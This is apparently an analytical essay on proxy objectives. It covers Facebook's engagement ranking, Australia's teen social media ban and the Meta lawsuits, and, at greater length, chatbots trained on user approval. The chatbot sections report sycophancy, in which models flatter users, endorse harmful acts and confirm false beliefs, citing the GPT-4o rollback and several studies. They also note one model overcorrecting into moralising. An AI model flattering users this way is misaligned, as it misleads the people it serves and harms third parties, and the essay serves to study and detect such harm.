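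On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. If the law had kept most under-16s off social media, it would have come close to the test Felton wants.

The ban has so far changed children's behaviour only slightly. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it began (*Early days, early insights*, 2026).

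| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their wellbeing, which would be expected even if social media were very harmful. If giving it up improved a child's wellbeing by 0.5 SD, a 4.4 percentage point fall in use would raise the average by only 0.022 SD, which a survey of this size would probably miss.

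Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. A teenager a month short of 16 is much like one a month past it, except that the law covers only the younger one. Among 408 adolescents, the researchers found no detectable jump in social media use at 16. However, they had planned the sample to detect a fall in daily use from 90 to 45 per cent, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

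The other figures are consistent with the law having an effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The 18-point gap between these changes might reflect the law, but the groups were small and teenagers' habits change with age. Comparing people on either side of 16 also misses any effect the two groups share. For example, if 15-year-olds leave a platform, their 16-year-old friends have less reason to use it.

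Friends may also explain why so few teenagers complied. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were following the ban after four months. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did. Compliance was well below that level, so those who had left had a reason to return, and two months later only about 5 per cent were still complying.

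The official evaluation will follow children for two years. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), it began with 4,121 children, each paired with a parent, and will combine five rounds of surveys with interviews, phone records, school test results and medical data. By the end of May 2026, only 127 children were still sharing data from their phones, and the regulator expects just 450 to 560 pairs to complete the last survey. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will survey young people four times.

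The ban is national, so the official study has no comparison group of Australian under-16s who are exempt from it. The regulator plans to compare children who comply with children who do not, but these groups may differ in other ways, such as how strict their parents are. It expects "stronger evidence of contribution than definitive evidence of attribution", meaning that the results may be consistent with the law having an effect without proving that it did. It also expects some benefits to take 5 to 10 years to appear, long after the study ends.

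### Why population trends are hard to attribute

Even a perfect natural experiment would not show how much of a past trend a technology caused. Felton distinguishes the effect of a cause, such as how much Facebook changes students' mental health, from the causes of an effect, such as why teenagers' mental health got worse. Felton knows of no formal method for answering the second kind of question about a population trend.

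Causes can strengthen each other, which makes it hard to say how much harm each one does. Suppose 20 per cent of teenagers are distressed. Social media alone would raise this to 21 per cent, and so would money worries alone, but together they raise it to 26 per cent. Removing either would bring the figure back to 21 per cent, so each appears to account for five of the six extra points. The two shares add up to 167 per cent of the rise. There is no single correct way to divide it, so a campaigner against social media and a campaigner against poverty could each correctly attribute most of the rise to a different problem.

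The other difficulty is that the comparison group disappears as a technology spreads. Once Facebook opened to everyone, no colleges were left without it, so the original rollout could not show the effects of ten years of use. People who still abstain are a poor substitute because they are unusual and other people's use affects them. The same problem arises with rents. If landlords who use pricing software charge more, their competitors can charge more too, so comparing the two groups would understate the software's effect.

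Researchers can use other countries as a comparison for Australia's ban. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed American teenagers at the same time as Australian ones, according to ECONtribute (2026). Other countries may not remain available as comparisons for long, since Britain announced plans for a similar ban in June 2026 and France's National Assembly has passed one for under-15s. If governments introduce their bans at different times, however, they will create a staggered rollout across countries, much like Facebook's across colleges.

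## Company documents and the social media trials

Internal records can show what a company set its feed to maximise, which outside researchers usually have to infer. They can also show what staff measured after a change and what managers knew when they decided whether to keep it. This evidence helps to distinguish an honest mistake from what Critch and Russell call willful indifference.

Much of what the public knows about Facebook's ranking comes from a large collection of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021.

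### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and wrote fewer posts of their own. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over professional content such as videos, because research suggested that passive viewing was bad for people. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report a less public motive, the fear among staff that users might eventually leave if the 2017 decline continued.

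Facebook called its new proxy objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found it meaningful to give and receive, and studied how extra likes or comments affected how often people posted. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these points:

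| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

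People in the survey cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, but the weights seem to reverse that. A significant comment counted 30 times as much as a like. If friends' actions counted in full, a friend's comment counted only about three times as much as a stranger's, and a stranger's long comment earned 9 points while a friend's like earned 1. The points did not depend on what anyone wrote, so an abusive paragraph earned as much as a consoling one.

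The change worked on the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed had a stake in the ranking, since its traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This does not prove that the comments caused the clicks, because a provocative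 headline could produce both.

Political parties gave Facebook's researchers more direct evidence. A Polish party estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and told the researchers that "you use what works". These accounts support Clementson's argument that ranking changes what people write, but they are self-reported, and a party has good reason to blame Facebook for its tone.

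### The proposed fixes and their cost

The most famous weight is the one for the "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017. Techdirt objects in *Let Me Rewrite That For You* that this headline is misleading, because "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" were worth five points too. The objection is fair as far as the engineers' intentions go, since they wanted to reward any strong response.

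Anger was also the least used reaction. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry clicks would have earned only about 3 per cent as many points as likes. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry clicks were much more common on political and health misinformation.

Staff proposed that year to count the angry reaction for less, and the company dropped the idea at the last minute. It cut all the reactions to 1.5 points in 2020, then set "angry" to zero that September. Company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence afterwards, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. Facebook had therefore spent about a year avoiding a change that turned out to cost it nothing measurable. (It adjusted other weights at about the same time, so the angry reaction may not account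 for the whole improvement.)

A second proposal, to reduce a ranking credit that staff called "downstream MSI", did threaten engagement. A post got this extra credit if the program expected people to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Staff had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In early tests, reducing the credit for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

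Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other posts. She briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and afterwards told colleagues that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz do not give the size of the expected loss, so it is hard to judge how much engagement Zuckerberg was protecting.

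An undated internal Facebook plan describes a test of the wider change in countries the company considered at risk. The test would cover every post because the software for recognising political posts missed too many of them in those countries. Staff planned to judge the test partly by its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI), the faulty measure that the change was meant to fix. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

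Facebook also tried to limit harm by halving the scores of suspect posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with half a billion points would still appear at the top of anyone's feed, so the safeguard failed on the posts that were spreading fastest.

Facebook's spokespeople replied that MSI was not a "sea change", that the company had tested it three times before launch, and that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. The last point is a reasonable caution, because the documents show that the ranking rewarded provocative posts and that staff repeatedly told managers so, but not how much angrier or more polarised it made anyone. Meta's trial of chronological feeds in the 2020 election cannot show this either, because it began in the month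 when the angry reaction's weight went to zero and so did not test the 2018 formula.

The collection is also selective. Just Security's *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3* describes eight complaints in which Haugen accused Facebook of misleading investors, and documents gathered for that purpose will naturally concentrate on problems the company knew about. Gizmodo later published 37 of the files on ranking, with redactions, and withheld two parts of a series of notes on MSI (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*).

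Many of the files record one employee's opinion. The 2018 presentation "Is Ranking Good?" argued that ranking had made online friendship shallower because people no longer had to see much from friends who bored them. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The weights and dates in the files are more reliable than such interpretations.

### Internal research on teenagers

The best-known of Haugen's documents concern Instagram. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal slide from 2019 which stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that girls struggling with each of 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Both findings come from asking girls how Instagram had affected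 them, which they may not know, and the girls were not compared with similar girls who did not use it.

In an experiment called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the number of likes on posts, which teenagers had said made them anxious. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall measures of wellbeing, the *Journal* reported, but the company made hidden likes an option the next year after executives argued that it would look good. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, uses the project to examine how commercial interests can conflict with safety work inside a company.

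In November 2025 Reuters reported on filings in lawsuits against Meta that described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs, who included American school districts, accused the company of burying evidence that its products cause harm. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed.

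The participants knew they had given up Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The result is still consistent with the outside trials described earlier. It provides little evidence about teenagers in particular, and the evidence for concealment is stronger than that for a large effect.

### The verdicts of March 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said the design of their platforms had made her use them compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. A challenge to the verdict failed in June, and appeals followed in July.

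Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection laws, according to News From The States. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers children faced on its platforms. The award is not an estimate of how much harm Meta did, because a company can mislead people about a danger whether it affects many children or few.

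The Los Angeles verdict is limited in a different way, because the jury had to decide only whether the companies' conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person. Lawyers choose such cases from among thousands, and people helped by social media have no reason to sue.

Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of 10 teenagers in every 1,000 by one standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average falls by 0.01 SD, which all the feed trials described earlier would probably have missed, yet each of the ten could have a sound case. Their cases would be just as sound if the feed also raised the wellbeing of the other 990 by 0.02 SD, which would make the average effect positive. A verdict for one plaintiff is therefore compatible with almost any average effect, including a beneficial one, and a tiny average effect does not show that the jury was wrong.

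Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, fears that such verdicts will restrict speech. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over design features such as endless scrolling. Masnick argues that people keep scrolling because of the posts, so holding platforms liable for the design amounts to holding them liable for the speech. Smaller sites that could not afford a trial might then remove anything risky.

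This objection is weaker for some features than for others. A company can switch off notifications at night without considering what anyone has posted. Ranking is harder to separate from speech, because it decides which posts people see.

### The settlement between Meta and the states

A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and lied about the risks. Before the trial, the judge refused to dismiss the case. According to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, the judge also found Meta's way of obtaining parental consent inadequate under the federal privacy law for children under 13.

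The trial opened on 18 August 2026, and the parties announced a settlement on 26 August. The court entered it as a judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. No jury decided whether the states' main allegations were true.

Accounts of the deal differ on its size. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that it settles the claims of 47 states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, including those of Washington, D.C. and three territories, and a payment of up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) reports 52 attorneys general and a payment of about $18 billion. Its total is probably larger because its list includes Texas, which negotiated separately.

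About $12.7 billion of Meta's figure is firm. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and making their own payments.

For users under 18, Meta must:

- limit use to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent lifts the limit;
- block both apps from midnight to 6 am, again unless a parent agrees otherwise;
- mute most notifications during school hours;
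- hide the number of likes;
- let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed that its recommendation systems do not personalise.

If YouTube and TikTok join, the daily limit drops to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Private messages are exempt from the time limits.

The published terms do not require Meta to change how it ranks the ordinary feed. The alternative feed is optional, although parents can impose it and Meta must remind teenagers that it exists. In the 2020 trial, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Meta's platforms, so the company has little commercial reason to promote one. The time limit is likely to matter more. Like the three hours reserved for friends in the earlier weekend example, it restricts how much of a teenager's day the program can take but does not change its objective. Hiding likes looks less promising, given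 the result of Project Daisy.

The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), a campaign group, makes a similar complaint about the business model, writing that the settlement deals with some of the harm but "does not touch what produced it". It calculates that each year's payment equals about ten days of Meta's profit. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue and could lead to further changes.

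The settlement may also make access to internal evidence less dependent on whistleblowers. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff and will publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement, not whether teenagers are better off. A new research foundation will study teenagers' wellbeing using data from users who consent, but those users may not be representative.

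## Evidence from chatbots trained on user approval

Training a chatbot on users' approval changes the answers it writes, whereas a feed only chooses among posts that people have already written. The intended goal is advice that serves the user, and the proxy objective is whether the user liked the answer. Goal and proxy can diverge through *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

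### How approval becomes a training signal

Companies collect approval in two main ways. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Nobody could rate every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers often train a second program, a *preference model*, to predict people's choices. In a common version, it gives answers A and B the scores a and b, and predicts that

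chance that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

If 60 per cent of people prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the flattering answer scores about 0.41 higher. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot that only maximised this score would flatter everyone, including the 40 per cent who prefer the frank answer.

In practice, developers combine several signals, and the weight given to each matters. In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to resign tomorrow without a new job.

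| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score, for accuracy and helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total if thumbs count for 10% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Total if thumbs count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer wins once thumbs count for more than 40 per cent.

People usually rate a chatbot's answer when they read it. If it advises them to resign from a job, they may not know for months whether the advice was good, and few will come back then to change the rating. The models that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate some of the simulated users, and OpenAI has described a milder case involving real ChatGPT users.

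### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after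 complaints about tone* reports. OpenAI's early assessment does not state how heavily each signal was weighted or compare the model with one trained without the new signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The offline tests, which used fixed sets of questions, covered personality and skills such as mathematics and coding, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the model had been trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them was not an independent check.

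Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the good metrics, and they released the update. Two days later, on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

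OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when live tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new models early. The company found this fault in days, partly because the flattery was obvious, whereas Robodebt lasted for years. The same tests could have passed a model only slightly more flattering, and users might not have noticed.

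### Experiments on flattering advice

The best-known measurements of how flattery affects users come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure of 49 per cent seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47.

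These rates count only answers that explicitly took a side. On the general requests, the typical model took a side in 885 cases, so a model that endorsed the user in 87 per cent of them would have explicitly endorsed only about a quarter of all 3,027 users. The Reddit comparison also exaggerates the difference between models and people in general, because the researchers chose only posts with a guilty verdict, which fixed the human rate at zero. However, they got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the baseline.

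The researchers then ran three randomised experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their lives and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much the endorsing version changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical version.

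| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style of answer varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live chat, they trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. A company that measured satisfaction or return visits would therefore have preferred the version that made people less willing to apologise.

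Flattery may not have caused the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral answers as mild approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people reconsider. Participants also gave the live chatbot only their own side of each conflict. Some of them were presumably right, and it is no harm if they apologise less.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared flattery with neutral answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two studies measured different outcomes, but it makes the criticism explanation more plausible. The second study is not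 an independent replication, because it didn't repeat the original comparison and Cheng and Lee co-wrote both papers.

Warning users about flattery seems to achieve little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) assigned 2,800 people to a flattering chatbot with no label, a reminder that it was an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning plus a description of the harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study does not test whether flattery itself has an effect.

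If the effect is real, it harms some people who never use a chatbot. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as harm to third parties. Someone who doesn't receive an apology has no way of knowing that a chatbot discouraged it.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has more recent figures for the company's own chatbot, Claude. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. A program then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view under pressure and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

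The study found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which users asked Claude for guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 per cent of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued with it. The 9 per cent is not comparable with the much higher rates that Cheng and colleagues found, because it counts only agreement that the grader judged excessive and comes from ordinary use rather than from questions chosen as a test.

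Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which users push back. To test them, it gave each model the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. The test may favour the newer model somewhat, because the company selected conversations in which older models had failed. Anthropic also changed other things between the versions, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

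In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 also gave slightly more answers that were excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, which suggests that a developer can overcorrect.

The trend across companies may be less encouraging. Gubailovsky (Губайловский), in the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing with users. Both findings could be true if Anthropic's progress is recent or unusual. Neither gives a rate for the leading models of late 2026, and Cheng and colleagues' figures are too old to use instead.

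### Severe cases in real conversations

Experimenters cannot ethically encourage someone's delusions to study the effects, so evidence about the worst cases comes mainly from records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they say occurs when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Transcripts seldom show these effects directly, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause them.

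One language model first removed conversations where disempowerment hardly arises, such as most coding help. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. A conversation would be rated severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a government plot, or if the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. The rates below are from a summary by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The last column applies them to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues assume.

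| Severe potential for | Rate | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Borrowed value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately and did not follow users from one to the next, so their study does not show how many people had the 76,000 daily conversations about false beliefs. Over a year, the total would be 76,000 people if the same people had one every day, or nearly 28 million if each person had only one. The study therefore cannot distinguish a small group in serious trouble from a very large group with one bad conversation each. The rates could also differ for other companies' chatbots.

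Rare events are hard to count accurately with an imperfect classifier. More than 95 per cent of the program's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would meet that standard. If the program wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate for false beliefs. The first step could also have lowered the rates, because it discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

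Some conversations also showed signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent a user seemed to have taken an action that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it at once. These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

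User ratings are the most direct evidence about approval as a proxy. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to mark it down, so ratings are least useful when users are completely deceived.

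The evidence does not establish that training on approval makes chatbots give more disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models by having Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented questions and selecting the answers that it scored highest. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little when there were more answers to choose from. Anthropic had trained that preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result may not apply to a model trained mainly on thumbs-up ratings.

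In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in Claude, in its users, or only in who chose to leave a rating. Studies of people who have come to harm have a more serious selection problem. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chats by users with bad outcomes, in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of messages. Those users were in the study because something had gone wrong, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

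Sharma and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of the conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Some users in Anthropic's study of personal guidance said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice at all. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the user would otherwise have asked.

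Outsiders cannot easily check this evidence because the companies hold the conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so another company could apply the same method to its own chatbot, but a university would need access to the data.

### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

Randomised trials that last for weeks can show what happens after a conversation ends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

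On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier research on ChatGPT.

Random assignment supports firmer conclusions about the chatbot's design. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, although these advantages faded among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but also slightly less dependent. These results count against the simple view that an expressive voice and intimate subjects make people dependent.

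The most worrying result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This result is also the hardest to interpret, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might become lonelier and therefore use the chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and earned $100 for finishing. The trial therefore included few people who use chatbots for hours because they want to.

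In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal problem with it 12 times. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral version.

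People who used the flattering chatbot also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). The researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. Flattery did not detectably change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or how willing they were to admit they might be wrong. It made them feel better after each conversation but did not improve their general mood over the three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other trials of similar length had similar results for mood. One is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with users over 20 sessions.

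These effects are larger than most of those in the feed trials, but the study's conditions made them easier to detect. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or dropping a friend, because flattery is most likely to matter there. People who mostly ask a chatbot for recipes would probably show a smaller effect. Three weeks is also too short to show whether satisfaction keeps falling or people get used to the flattery and discount it.

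In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering version was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 per cent. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Letting people choose a style would help those who want frank advice to avoid a flattering default, but most users would still end up with the flattering version.

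## How to detect harm that no single case reveals

Someone who prefers a flattering chatbot has no reason to report it, and most safety systems depend on reports. For example, a driver tells the manufacturer that the brakes failed, an investigator examines the car, and the company recalls the model. This works because the driver knows that something went wrong and roughly what caused it.

People harmed by a system that pursues a proxy objective often know about neither the objective nor the harm, partly because they cannot see how the system treats anyone else. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* points out that a customer may pay more than others for the same service without ever finding out. The operator holds everyone's records and could compare them, but it has little reason to do so if its own measure of success is improving.

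People who do complain usually get an answer only about their own case. Thomas and Bartolo argue that Western ideas of harm are tied to one person, one action and one moment. Australia's tribunal, for example, cancelled Robodebt debts one at a time.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Suppose a system harms 1,000 people a month and 10 per cent of them report it, so the operator receives 100 reports. The operator then reduces the number of people harmed to 800 and adds a simple reporting button, which raises the reporting rate to 25 per cent. Reports double to 200, although the number of people harmed has fallen by a fifth.

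### Methods of detection

| Method | What it could detect | Who would run it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident register | New kinds of harm that people notice | Regulator or charity | Misses unnoticed harm and cannot give a rate |
| Assessment before launch | Foreseeable risks, such as a badly chosen training label | Operator, with a regulator checking | Operator judges its own product |
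| Test accounts | What a system shows in response to given behaviour | Universities, journalists, regulators | Accounts may not behave like real users |
| Donated data | What real users saw | Universities, charities | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Held-back group | Average effect of a feature on individuals | Operator | Misses most effects that users have on one another |
| Repeated survey | Changes that people can report | Independent body or operator | Cannot isolate the cause |
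| Population monitoring | Trends in health, prices or trust | Public health or statistics agency | Cannot isolate the cause, and may be slow |
| Random re-examination of decisions | Scattered errors | Public auditor | Needs a known right answer |

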